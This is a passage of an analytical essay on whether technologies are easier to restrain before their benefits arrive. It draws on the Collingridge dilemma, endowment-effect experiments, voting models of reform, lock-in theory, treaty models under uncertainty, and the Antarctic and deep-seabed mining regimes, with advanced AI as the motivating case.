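# Anticipated and realized value: when a technology can still be given up

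## The question and the terms it needs

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop, deploy or use a technology that some actor had reason to want. Governments have made such decisions about weapons and power stations, medical regulators about certain kinds of trial, and scientists about some of their own experiments. These decisions have come at different stages, from when a technology was only an idea to when people used it every day.

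A common view in writing on technology policy is that people can give up a technology more easily before its benefits arrive than after. The claim matters in practice for artificial intelligence, because anyone who thinks more advanced systems may need limits has to decide when to press for them. Most of the evidence, though, comes from older technologies.

"More easily" covers three different claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

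- **Frequency:** people adopt restraint more often before the payoffs arrive.
- **Cost:** restraint costs its supporters less at that stage, in money, votes or enemies made.
- **Durability:** restraint lasts longer if people adopt it at that stage.

Restraining a technology early may mean giving up little, but the restraint may not last. A legislature could outlaw a machine that nobody can build, then repeal the law in the year the machine starts to work. Early restraint could also be rare, even when little would be lost, because nobody yet knows of a harm that would make them ask for it. It can also be expensive, for example for a firm that has put ten years and most of its capital into an aircraft that has never carried a passenger.

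Late restraint may last longer because people have seen the damage. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, an article by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of advanced AI, offers some evidence. Opponents of human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, still cite the Tuskegee syphilis study, an American medical scandal that ended in 1972. The article leaves open whether such memories cause the opposition or are only used to justify it.

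### Value, and who receives it

Anticipated value is the benefit people think a technology could bring, weighted by how likely they think it is. If investors see a one-in-ten chance that a machine will earn $1 billion a year, its anticipated value to them is $100 million a year. Realized value is the benefit someone already receives. If the machine works and earns that $1 billion a year, giving it up costs the investors the full amount, whereas giving it up beforehand would have cost them an expected $100 million a year.

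Early restraint therefore gives up less expected value than late restraint, at least for technologies that might have failed. It is harder to tell whether the arrival of a payoff makes any further difference. Testing this would require comparing technologies of similar expected value at the moment of decision, such as one that is certain to yield $100 million a year and one with a one-in-ten chance of yielding $1 billion a year.

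A payoff is also always a payoff to someone. A program may save its users an hour a day while the company behind it loses money on every one of them. The company's engineers, meanwhile, have drawn salaries from the start, and a government may care about none of this and want the program for its army. Asking whether "the" payoff has arrived makes no sense until one names the recipient: users, owners, workers or states. (Owners are a special case, since they can sell shares today in profits that do not exist yet.)

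This matters a good deal for the historical evidence. AI Impacts looked at three technologies that people had held back and estimated the value at stake at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars. But much of that value would have gone to the public. Releasing Covid vaccines two months earlier would have saved many lives, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more. AI Impacts could not tell whether the temptation any actor faced was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and called this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

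A limit is not yet binding if it forbids nothing that anyone can currently do. Such limits overlap with preemptive bans, which are prohibitions agreed before a technology is in use. But a preemptive ban may bind from its first day if somebody already has a development programme that they would have to close.

A reversal is the repeal, relaxation, expiry or open disregard of an earlier restraint. Reversals are the test of a restraint's durability, but their absence can mislead if the restraint was not yet binding. If a rule stood for thirty years, and for twenty-five of them nobody had the means to break it, almost all the evidence of its durability comes from the other five.

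### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known argument about timing comes from the British technology scholar David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's unwanted effects, he argued, people must know that it does or will do harm, and they must be able to change it. His dilemma is that these two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, people can change the technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

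Collingridge called the two sides the "prediction horn" and the "control horn", and illustrated them with the motor car. In 1908 people could still have changed the design and use of cars without much trouble, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the problem of lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Seventy years later everyone could see the effects, and changing the car had become very difficult.

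Collingridge argued that control gets harder because of entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the first one, so changing it means changing them too. Edward Parson, in the UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, puts more weight on the constituencies that form around a technology and acquire an interest in keeping it. The Lieber Institute, part of the US Military Academy at West Point, applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation*. It expects that armies will find algorithmic targeting much harder to remove once it has spread through their software, doctrine and procurement.

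The control horn is close to the claim about payoffs, but entrenchment can make a technology hard to drop even when its users get little from it, because so much else would have to change. The prediction horn supports the cost claim but weakens the frequency claim. Early restraint may require little sacrifice and still be rare, because nobody can yet give a good reason for it.

Collingridge's formula leaves out a further asymmetry. Parson observes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be anticipated, concrete, immediate and private, while its harms tend to be unanticipated, diffuse, delayed and collective. If he is right, the people who hope to gain from a technology may organise well before they gain anything, and the early period is less open to change than it looks.

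The dilemma is less absolute than its fame suggests. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), found that writers on responsible innovation cite it constantly but seldom engage with the rest of Collingridge's book, most of which is about ways out. His main remedy was corrigibility, which means preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that someone who cannot predict a technology's effects cannot tell how much to spend on it. In 1908, for example, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring exhaust fumes. He also points out that most technologies fall between the dilemma's two extremes, with effects that people can partly predict. The electric car of 1990 was new, but its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

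Parson reaches a similar view from the record of environmental and safety regulation since 1980. Regulators did well where a new technology carried a familiar risk, such as a known pollutant, and where operators could build precautions into equipment and routines, as in civil aviation. They also did well where the risk came from the research itself rather than from later use. Among the things they struggled with were diffuse and weakly defined capabilities. A technology's stage is therefore only one factor in whether people can control it.

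### Two collections of cases

Two efforts to gather historical cases of restraint come up often in this debate. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, described the larger one in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). In online comments on related work, he said the list had about 160 candidate cases, but was preliminary, and that many cases needed further analysis. He used his own judgement to rate how strong each restraint was and how far it carries over to advanced AI.

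Maas defines restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely, which is narrower than the definition above because it excludes temporary decisions. But his Verfassungsblog essay also covers long delays in which nobody decided anything. Weavers went some five thousand years without the flying shuttle because nobody thought of it. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because many wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The essay also includes projects that were deliberately abandoned, such as radiological weapons and a Soviet plan for a national computer network. Only the deliberate decisions bear on the claim about timing.

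AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* set a stricter test, under which a case counts if an actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of downsides that would not have fallen directly on that actor. This excludes programmes cancelled because they were losing money. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then picked a "promising" example to study in depth.

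AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, last updated in October 2023, lists only three investigated cases (geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials) and eleven plausible ones that nobody had investigated. Its estimates of value are rough. The list values nuclear power at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, while the group's summary article gives tens of billions in some countries. The dating is also awkward, because the nuclear entry runs from an American power station cancelled in 1964 to Germany's 2011 decision to shut its reactors, so one case includes restraint both before and after a plant began producing electricity.

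Neither collection can settle the frequency claim, because both contain only technologies that people held back or were slow to take up. Calculating a rate also requires knowing how many technologies people could have restrained at each stage but did not. Without that number, a count will tend to show more early restraint than late, because fewer technologies survive to the later stage. Suppose 1,000 technologies each have a 5 per cent chance of being restrained before they deliver value, which gives 50 early cases. If half of the remaining 950 then fail for ordinary commercial reasons, and the 475 survivors face the same 5 per cent chance after they have delivered value, there will be about 24 late cases. A collector would find about twice as many early cases as late ones, even though restraint was equally likely at both stages.

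Another bias runs the opposite way. As Maas points out in a Verfassungsblog essay, people remember dangerous new weapons and failed treaties, while proposals that nobody built end up as footnotes or leave no public record. The earlier the restraint, the less evidence of it remains. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so a raw count from either list is not very reliable. It is better to examine the cases one at a time, to see what people expected to gain, what they did, and why.

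### Restrained early, or worth little?

People may restrain a technology early because they think it is worth little, and it is easy to credit the timing instead. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, distinguishes restraint from a lack of interest in useless technologies. Leaving a useless technology unbuilt takes no willpower, so the relevant evidence is restraint over technologies with large economic value. Her list of those includes nuclear energy, geoengineering, human cloning and much medical research. She is less sure about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and wonders whether they "just aren't useful".

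Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, push the doubt much further. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, so they have a stake in the answer. They argue that societies can hold back nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectricity do nearly the same job at nearly the same price. Human cloning, they say, would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so we can learn little from one generation without it. They argue that attempts to forgo a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages.

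The point about cloning is sound and applies to every limit that nobody has yet had a strong reason to break. But if the only evidence of a technology's low value is that people managed to give it up, no case could count against the wider argument. Maas describes how later observers reason this way: when a state drops a promising technology over its risks or costs, they tend to assume that it was never viable and that the state knew this. Budgets and forecasts from the time, and the behaviour of rivals who carried on, are a better guide than hindsight to what the people who held back believed they were giving up.

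Maas thinks that timing, or something close to it, matters. The features he lists as seeming to have helped past restraint include long development paths with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way. He adds that this feature looks weaker or absent in AI.

A two-by-two table is needed to separate value from timing. "Expected value" here means the value that people who could have had the technology placed on it when they gave it up or held it back, whether or not they were right. For a technology already in use, that is the benefit they expected to go on receiving. The top row does little to test the claim, since almost any theory predicts that people will drop what they do not want, and technologies that deliver little often disappear without anyone deciding anything. The real test is the comparison between the two cells of the bottom row. Some placements are disputable.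 For example, Grace would keep human cloning where it is, while Barnett and colleagues would probably move it to the top row.

| | Payoff not yet arrived | Payoff already arrived |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected value low** | Radiological weapons | Weather modification in war |
| **Expected value high** | Human cloning; geoengineering; the American supersonic airliner | Nuclear power in Germany and Italy; chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) |

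## Why a gain not yet enjoyed may be easier to give up

Giving up a technology early means giving up less expected value, because the technology might have failed. The stronger claim is that even when the expected value is the same, people find it harder to give up a benefit they already have than an uncertain one.

Three ideas from economics support this claim. People seem to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain they fail to get. Voters may oppose a change when they cannot tell whether they will gain from it, then defend it once they have gained. And people who use a technology may come to depend on it.

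### Losses and missed gains

Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. It would explain the endowment effect, in which people value a thing more once they own it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, tested for this effect with coffee mugs. In one experiment, 44 Cornell students first traded tokens that they could redeem for a fixed sum, which varied by student. Then every second student received a mug that sold for $6 at the campus bookstore. The owners marked the prices at which they would sell, and the other students marked the prices at which they would buy.

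If owning a mug made no difference to how much a student valued it, about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. The students had traded tokens at the expected rate. But in four rounds of trading mugs, they never sold more than four in a round, and in one round they sold only one. The median owner wanted $5.25 while the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75, and the gap did not close with practice.

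Buyers had to spend their own money, which complicates comparing them with owners. A later experiment with 77 students at Simon Fraser University added "choosers", who owned no mug but could pick, at each price, between a mug and the cash. Choosers and owners faced the same material choice, since both would go home with either a mug or the money. The median owner still valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12, close to the buyers' $2.87. A repeat with 117 students at the University of British Columbia gave medians of $7.00 for owners, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers.

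The choosers matter most for the claim about timing because taking the cash meant only missing out on a mug, whereas owners had to give up one they already had. Owners wanted about twice as much money. If the same ratio held for technologies, which nobody has shown, users would resist losing a benefit worth $100 million a year about as strongly as missing out on one worth $200 million. Kahneman and colleagues mention in a footnote that the effect seemed weaker when people received only a chance of getting a good, or a right to get it later. People waiting for a new technology are in a similar position, but the footnote reports only an impression from informal pilot experiments.

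Other researchers have questioned whether the mug experiments show loss aversion. In 2005 Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reproduced the original gap, then trained their subjects thoroughly in the pricing procedure, gave them practice and kept their answers anonymous. The gap for mugs disappeared, which suggested that people had misunderstood the task. Kahneman and colleagues had tried to rule this out with the tokens, because a confusing procedure should have disrupted that market too. But tokens were easier to price, since each student's form listed the token's value.

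Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden repeated Plott and Zeiler's procedure in 2011. They too found no gap for mugs, but they did find one for lottery tickets. This is a problem for the claim about timing, because a lottery ticket is a gain not yet enjoyed. People who hold only a chance of something may already be reluctant to part with it.

David Gal, a marketing scholar, explains the mug prices by inertia. According to Wikipedia's *Endowment effect*, he argues that neither owners nor buyers have an exact value in mind, so neither has much reason to trade within a range of prices. In 2018 he and Derek Rucker argued more broadly that the evidence does not show that losses generally outweigh gains. But inertia alone does not easily explain why the choosers' valuations were closer to the buyers' than to the owners' in both experiments. Choosers had no mug to keep and no purchase to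 avoid, so if inertia were the only cause, their valuations should have been about midway between the two.

Which explanation is right affects when a technology can be given up. If people dislike losing what they have, a technology becomes harder to give up once they have it. If they mostly stick with the default, whether they give it up depends on what would happen if nobody acted, and the technology may well go ahead.

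People's reluctance to give something up also depends on why they hold it and how easily they can replace it. Kahneman and colleagues expected no endowment effect for goods that people hold only to resell or can easily replace. Users with no good substitute for a technology should therefore be the most reluctant to give it up. An investor who plans to sell their shares next year has less reason to be attached to the technology.

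It is also unclear whether this applies to legislatures. The experiments involved no legislators, and the students were deciding about their own mugs, whereas legislators decide mostly about other people's benefits. Kahneman and colleagues did expect organisations to show the effect. They predicted, for example, that firms would keep divisions they would never consider buying. They also argued that disputes are harder to settle when concessions feel like losses than when they mean forgone gains. These were extrapolations from the experiments, with some supporting examples. Loss aversion probably affects legislatures mainly through voters, who may punish a politician more for taking something away than for failing to provide it. Where a technology's users are few or badly organised, their reluctance to give it up may not change any votes.

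### Voters who cannot tell whether they will gain

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, asked why governments so often fail to adopt policies that would raise total income. Their explanation, which does not depend on loss aversion, is that some voters do not know whether a reform will help or hurt them. All the voters in their model are rational, do not mind risk, and know how many people the reform will help and how many it will hurt.

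In their example, scaled to 100 voters, a reform would give 60 people 0.2 each and take 0.2 from each of the other 40. Forty of the winners already work in the industry that will grow, so they know they will gain. The other 60 voters work in the industry that will shrink. Twenty of them will move to the growing industry and gain, but none of them knows in advance which twenty. Each therefore expects (20 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2)/60, or about −0.07, and votes no. The reform fails by 60 votes to 40. If a government imposed it anyway, the 60 winners would then vote to keep it.

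The result can be the same even when the gains are much larger. Suppose 51 people out of 100 would gain 5 each and 49 would lose 1 each, but only 49 of the winners know they would gain. The other 51 people, two winners and 49 losers, don't know which they are, so each expects (2 × 5 − 49 × 1)/51, or about −0.76, and votes no. The group therefore turns down a net gain of 206 by 51 votes to 49. If the change is made anyway, all 51 winners then support it.

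Fernandez and Rodrik saw this pattern in trade policy. Governments in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s opened their economies against the wishes of business, and business later became the policy's staunchest defender. All of these governments were authoritarian, so they could go ahead without support. These are the leading cases of trade liberalisation in the developing world, and reforms that governments attempted and then dropped might not show the same pattern.

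The model applies to technology if we treat adoption as the reform. Suppose a city votes on whether to admit driverless taxis. Many residents cannot tell whether they will end up with cheaper journeys or without a job, so they vote no. If the taxis come anyway and most people gain, most will vote to keep them. The technology would therefore be easier to give up before its benefits arrive, even if nobody were loss-averse.

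But the same kind of uncertainty can also help a change pass. Fernandez and Rodrik give an example in which 30 voters in 100 gain 0.3 each and the other 70 lose about 0.07 each. Only ten of the winners know they will gain. The other 90 voters each expect a small gain of about 0.015, so everyone votes yes. Similarly, a technology that might make some people rich but would leave most people slightly worse off could win early approval from many who will lose by it.

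Fernandez and Rodrik still expect an overall bias towards the status quo, because voters who pass a reform by mistake find out how they fare under it, and the losers can then repeal it. A reform that voters reject at the outset stays rejected, since they learn nothing new by keeping things as they are.

Ciccone (2001) used their trade model to argue that repeal is less likely than this suggests. A reform gives more people a reason to move into the activities that benefit from it. Once they have moved, they vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it with full information at the start. In the taxi example, a former driver who has retrained to maintain the new fleet has a job to protect. Ciccone's argument therefore strengthens the case that late restraint is hard, but it weakens the case that early restraint is easy, because uncertain voters may welcome a technology.

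Opposition may also peak after a few people have begun to benefit. In *Collective Experimentation*, Freer, Martinelli and Wang analyse a group that tries a risky policy and votes in stages on whether to continue. If a minority learn early that they will gain, the others may stop the policy under majority rule, because they fear that enough winners will emerge by the final vote to impose it on everyone else. In such a group, the first gains make restraint more likely, so restraint need not get steadily harder as the benefits arrive.

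### Dependence on a technology in use

The standard account of how early use shapes later choices comes from the economist Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). It models two rival technologies with increasing returns to adoption, so each becomes more attractive as more people use it. One reason is that engineers learn from experience and improve the design. Another is that users benefit from one another. *Path Dependence*, an article in the economic history encyclopedia EH.net, gives the example of a track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it.

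Arthur had worked through the model in an earlier paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), which discusses steam and petrol cars as a possible case. Suppose drivers come to the market one at a time, in random order, to replace a worn-out carriage. Each must buy one kind of car and keep it. Half naturally prefer steam and half petrol. Before anyone has bought a car, each driver would get 7 units more benefit from the preferred kind. Every earlier buyer of one kind adds 2 units to its value for the next driver.

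At first each driver buys the kind he or she prefers, so the lead passes back and forth like the running score in a series of coin tosses. If petrol gets three buyers ahead, its lead is worth 6 units, and a driver who likes steam still chooses steam. If petrol gets four ahead, its lead is worth 8 units and outweighs the preference for steam. From then on everybody buys petrol, and each purchase adds to its lead. In general, the losing side gives in when

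lead in number of users > initial preference ÷ value added by each user,

which here is 7 ÷ 2, or 3.5. Steam could have won in just the same way. With these numbers one side or the other gets four ahead after sixteen buyers on average. Economists call the result lock-in.

Lock-in is easy to undo at first. When petrol is four ahead, a subsidy of 2 units would persuade the next steam-lover to choose steam. When it is 100 ahead, its lead is worth 200 units, so the subsidy would have to exceed 193. Arthur concluded that small taxes and subsidies have no effect once the market has settled on one technology. He thought something similar might have happened to real cars in North America, where one or two petrol designs gained a temporary edge over steam between 1896 and 1898. He tentatively suggested that steam might have been the better choice if engineers had developed it as far as petrol.

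Arthur's model is hard to apply to restraint because every driver in it has to buy a car. It shows why people may be unable to switch from petrol to steam, but as far as the model goes, a society stuck with one design could still give up driving.

One can extend the model by replacing steam cars with the option of having no car. As more people drive, shops move to the edge of town and bus routes close, so life without a car gets worse and the next person has more reason to buy one. The same arithmetic then applies, and cars do become harder to give up as more people use them. But this extension needs evidence for each technology, because a technology can spread widely without making its alternatives worse.

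Some technologies also become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive once engineers have dammed the best sites, and Arthur expected most ways of generating power to reach diminishing returns eventually. In his model, such technologies share the market. A country that relies on several of them may be able to drop one even after that technology has supplied a lot of electricity. This fits Barnett and colleagues' argument that societies can hold back nuclear power because other sources do nearly the same job.

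Dependence can also arise before the payoff. The number of adopters drives lock-in, and a technology may have many adopters while its manufacturers are still losing money. Arthur found that expectations can strengthen lock-in, since people who think a technology will win have a reason to choose it now. The control side of the Collingridge dilemma, that technologies become harder to change as they spread, can therefore apply before anyone makes a profit.

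### When development is the default

All of these arguments favour early restraint only if going without the technology counts as the status quo. Often, developing it is the status quo. A software company usually needs nobody's permission to develop a new product, and it will carry on unless somebody stops it. Restraint is then the change, so any bias towards the status quo favours developing the technology.

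Fernandez and Rodrik say their logic applies to any reform with partly uncertain winners and losers, so it can be applied to a ban on a new technology. With the same numbers as before, 40 people in 100 know that the ban would protect them, perhaps because the technology would replace them at work. Of the other 60, 20 would be better off under the ban and 40 worse off, but they don't know who is in which group, so they vote no. The ban fails, even though 60 people (the first 40 and the 20 who would benefit) would have supported it once it was in place.

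Loss aversion can also make people resist giving up a gain they have not yet enjoyed. Kahneman and colleagues note that people measure gains and losses from a reference point, which often includes an expectation that present arrangements will continue. Engineers who expect their project to go on, or owners who have paid for its expected profits, may experience a ban as a loss long before the project has benefited any user.

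Whether stopping a technology requires action depends partly on the law. In most countries a company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, so inaction keeps the medicine off the market. Status quo bias therefore favours restraint before approval and the medicine afterwards. The claim that a technology is easier to give up before people benefit from it depends on this shift, so it should hold best where a technology needs a licence, public money or a vote to proceed, and less well where private firms can develop and sell it without permission.

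However, an early refusal to restrain a technology may be less final than Fernandez and Rodrik's model suggests. In the model, a rejected reform stays rejected because voters learn nothing from the status quo. But when the status quo is a technology that keeps developing, people find out who gains from it and who suffers. A rejected ban loses support if they find mostly benefits, but may pass on a later vote if they find mostly harms.

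Collingridge pointed out that a technology's harms are hard to foresee early on, but people may not act even when they foresee a harm. Suppose a machine has a one-in-ten chance of working, and would then bring benefits worth $1 billion a year and harms worth $2 billion. Banning it in advance gives up an expected $100 million a year to avoid an expected $200 million. The case for the ban is as sound as it would be once the machine worked, but only a tenth as much is at stake on each side, so fewer people will bother to fight for it. If nobody has thought of the harm, the ban appears to cost $100 million a year and achieve nothing.

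Once a technology is in use, both its users and the people it harms have something to lose. If losses weigh about twice as much as missed gains, that holds for a ruined livelihood as well as a favourite product. Restricting the technology at that stage would then meet more resistance from its users, but also have more support from the people it harms.

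## Agreements made before anyone knew who would gain

Uncertainty about who will gain can make voters reject a change, as in Fernandez and Rodrik's model. It can also help governments agree on a restraint, if each fears losing out without one. In *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, Finus and Pintassilgo trace the usual name for this condition, the veil of uncertainty, to the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan in 1985.

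People are behind such a veil when they must agree on a rule before they know who will gain or lose by it. Brennan and Buchanan expected the veil to be thicker for rules that cover many cases and last a long time, because people find it harder to work out how such rules will affect them. A dairy farmer will fight a cut in support for milk prices, for example, but might accept a rule against government interference in any price, since he cannot easily tell whether it would leave him poorer. The idea resembles the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice as if they did not know who they were, except that Brennan and Buchanan's farmer knows who he is and is only unsure how the rule will affect him over time.

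The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to treaties. In *The politics of international regime formation*, Young (1989) asked why states agree on some shared problems but fail to agree on others that look similar, and proposed a model he called institutional bargaining. He later argued that states agree more easily when they do not know how an agreement will divide the gains.

### A prize that only one state can win

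Suppose two states share an unexplored sea. Surveyors will soon find a mineral deposit worth 100, equally likely to be on either state's side. A ban on mining would be worth 60 to each state, because both fish there. Before the survey, each state expects 50 from mining and 60 from the ban, so both sign. If the ban is proposed after the survey, the state with the deposit can get 100 from mining but only 60 from the ban, so it refuses to sign.

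The deposit is worth 100 to the two states together throughout. The survey doubles one state's expected share and reduces the other's to nothing, and this change alone prevents the ban. The veil is therefore a reason to act early even when a technology's total expected value stays the same.

If the deposit is worth 140, each state expects 70 from mining, and neither signs even before the survey. In general, a state with a probability *p* of winning a prize worth *V* accepts a ban worth *B* to it if

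*B* > *p* × *V*,

whereas a state that has already won accepts the ban only if *B* > *V*. The veil makes a difference when *B* lies between the two. It works best with many contenders whose chances are equal. If ten states had equal chances at the deposit worth 140, each would expect only 14 from mining, and a ban worth 60 would attract them all.

Uncertainty about who will gain does little to help states agree when one of them is ahead. Suppose one of the two states owns the only mining ships and has a 70 per cent chance of getting the deposit worth 100. It expects 70 from mining, so it refuses the ban even though it does not yet know whether it will win.

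The veil makes it easier to get both states to sign the ban, but it does not make them comply. Once the survey is done, the winner would be 40 better off outside the ban. It will stay only if it would lose at least that much by leaving, perhaps because the treaty makes withdrawal slow or because other states would retaliate.

A late agreement is still possible if the states can pay each other. The winner needs 40 to accept the ban, and the ban is worth 60 to the loser. Any payment between 40 and 60 therefore leaves both better off. If the deposit were worth 140, the winner would need 80, and the loser would not pay that much.

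Negotiators may rarely be as ignorant as the example requires. A post on the economics site Econlib (2010) objects that most constitutional rules lock in existing political advantages, and cites the American constitution as evidence. A treaty can do the same if the states writing it already have the ships, the money or a claim to the territory.

### What models of environmental treaties find

Economists have studied the veil most closely in models of treaties to cut pollution. In *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, Na and Shin (1998) modelled three countries that first decide whether to join a treaty and then how much pollution to cut. Every country benefits from every cut, so each is tempted to stay out and let the others cut pollution.

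For example, suppose the model has three countries, and each unit of pollution cut, by whichever country, is worth 1 to the first, 2 to the second and 3 to the third. Cutting *y* units costs a country *y*²/2. A country outside the treaty cuts until the next unit would cost it more than that unit is worth to it alone. A member cuts until the next unit would cost it more than that unit is worth to all members combined.

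If the countries do not know how much each will gain, each expects a unit of cuts to be worth 2. When all three join, each cuts 6 units. The 18 units are worth 36 to each country and its own cuts cost it 18, which leaves 18. If one country stayed out, it would cut 2 units and the other two would cut 4 each. Those 10 units would be worth 20 to it and its own cuts would cost it 2, which also leaves 18. It gains nothing by leaving, so the treaty just holds.

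If the countries learn their positions before they negotiate, no treaty holds. In a treaty of three, the country that values a unit at 1 would receive 18 and pay 18, for a net benefit of zero. It stays out because that gives it 10.5. The other two cannot sustain a treaty either, because the one that values a unit at 2 gets 9.5 inside it and 10 with no treaty. Total cuts fall from 18 units to 6, and the three countries' combined net benefit falls from 54 to 29. Na and Shin concluded that countries are more likely to agree the sooner they negotiate, and that better scientific information could even do harm.

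The advantage looks smaller with more countries. Finus and Pintassilgo found that with four or more, a treaty attracts three members if the countries are uncertain and two if they are not, so the veil would add one member in a world of 190 countries. Fujita, in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, also extended the model to more countries and found no significant difference between negotiating before and after countries learn their positions.

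What the countries are uncertain about also matters. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, separated uncertainty about how costs and benefits will fall on each country from uncertainty about the problem as a whole. Only the first resembles Brennan and Buchanan's veil. If nobody knows how bad the pollution is, but every country will suffer equally, no country will win or lose relative to the others. For that case, Finus and Pintassilgo found that the same number of countries join whether or not they know how bad it is, but they do better if they know, since otherwise they spend too much on a mild problem or too little on a severe one. Kolstad (2007) found instead that this shared uncertainty reduced the number of countries willing to join.

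Payments between countries change the result again. Kolstad, in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, measured the difficulty of an agreement by the payments needed to make everyone willing to sign, and found that uncertainty made agreement easier. In the two-state example, the payment needed is likewise zero before the survey and 40 after it. But if countries can make such payments easily, they have less need of uncertainty to reach agreement. Finus and Pintassilgo found that, with nine or more countries and a well-designed system of payments, treaties were larger when everyone knew their position, because countries that differ have more to gain from sharing out the work.

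In *The role of uncertainty and learning*, Finus and Pintassilgo (2013) later judged that the conditions in which the veil helps are "rather the exception than the rule". The models therefore support early agreement mainly when the uncertainty is about who will gain, the contenders have similar chances, and the eventual losers could not practically compensate the winners.

Three sets of negotiators have written rules for minerals that nobody could yet extract: in Antarctica, on the deep seabed and on the Moon.

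### Antarctica

Seven states claim parts of Antarctica. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze the dispute over their claims but did not address mining. In 1973 a research ship drilling in the Ross Sea found traces of natural gas, and the first oil crisis began that year. A much-repeated estimate from the 1970s put the recoverable oil off West Antarctica at 45 billion barrels, although nobody had found a commercial deposit.

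The treaty's consultative parties, the member states with a vote, began negotiating rules for minerals in 1982. They wanted to finish before a discovery gave any of them something to defend, which is the argument from the veil of ignorance. The veil was only partial, because the claimant states knew where their claims were, but nobody knew which claims were worth having.

In 1988 the negotiators adopted the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities. It would have allowed mining only under strict conditions and in areas that its governing commission had agreed by consensus to open. The convention could not enter into force without the states that claimed territory in Antarctica, and it never did, because two of them, Australia and France, announced in 1989 that they would not join.

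Nobody had found a deposit in the meantime, so the veil does not explain this change of mind. Two oil spills early in 1989, one off the Antarctic Peninsula and the much larger *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska, had made the possible damage easier to picture, and environmental groups were campaigning for a complete ban. The price of oil had also fallen by about half in 1986. In terms of the two-state example, *B* had risen and *V* had fallen.

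In 1991 the consultative parties signed the Madrid Protocol, which bans any activity relating to Antarctic minerals except scientific research. The United States refused to sign without a way to withdraw. The protocol took effect in 1998.

People often say that the ban expires in 2048, but it has no expiry date. Until then the consultative parties can lift it only by unanimous agreement. From 2048 any one of them can call a conference to review the protocol, and the rules for changing it become slightly looser:

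- A majority of the parties must vote for the change, including at least 20 of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991.
- Three quarters of the current consultative parties must then ratify it, including all 26 of the original ones.
- A binding set of rules for mining must be in force before the ban can end.

Each of the 26 can therefore still block a change by declining to ratify it. Under the exit provision that the United States wanted, any party can give notice to leave if the conference adopts a change to the ban but the change has not entered into force three years later. The party can then leave two years after giving notice. A state that wanted to mine could leave around 2053 at the earliest, and only after winning the vote at the conference.

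The ban has held since 1998, but only while states have had little commercial reason to mine. Drilling under drifting ice, thousands of kilometres from a port, would be a poor investment while oil is easier to extract elsewhere. Russia has carried out seismic surveys, which it describes as science, and in 2020 its state geological company estimated that the areas it had studied could hold about 70 billion tonnes of oil and gas. Other governments have questioned the purpose of these surveys, but no state has applied to drill.

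### The deep seabed

Seabed mining seemed likely to bring larger gains, and sooner. Potato-sized nodules of rock containing manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt lie across much of the deep Pacific floor. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that states treat the international seabed as the common heritage of mankind. He expected an international agency to be earning about $6 billion a year from it by 1975.

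The negotiators put his principle into Part XI of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Part XI created the International Seabed Authority (ISA), whose permission any miner would need. It also gave the ISA its own mining arm, limited how much companies could produce, and required them to sell their technology to that arm and to developing countries.

By then there was little uncertainty about who would gain. Mining consortia led by firms from a handful of industrial countries had tested equipment at sea, while countries such as Zambia and Zaire knew that cheap seabed metal would hurt their mines. The United States, whose companies were among the leaders, was in much the same position as the state with a 70 per cent chance. The Reagan administration refused to sign because it objected to the production limits, the forced sale of technology, and the possibility that other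 states could later amend the rules without American consent. Britain and West Germany did not sign either.

The United States also had its own law for licensing deep-sea mining, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which Congress had passed in 1980 as an interim measure while the talks continued. Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issued four exploration licences under the act in 1984. The holders gave up two of them in the 1990s, and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin still has the other two.

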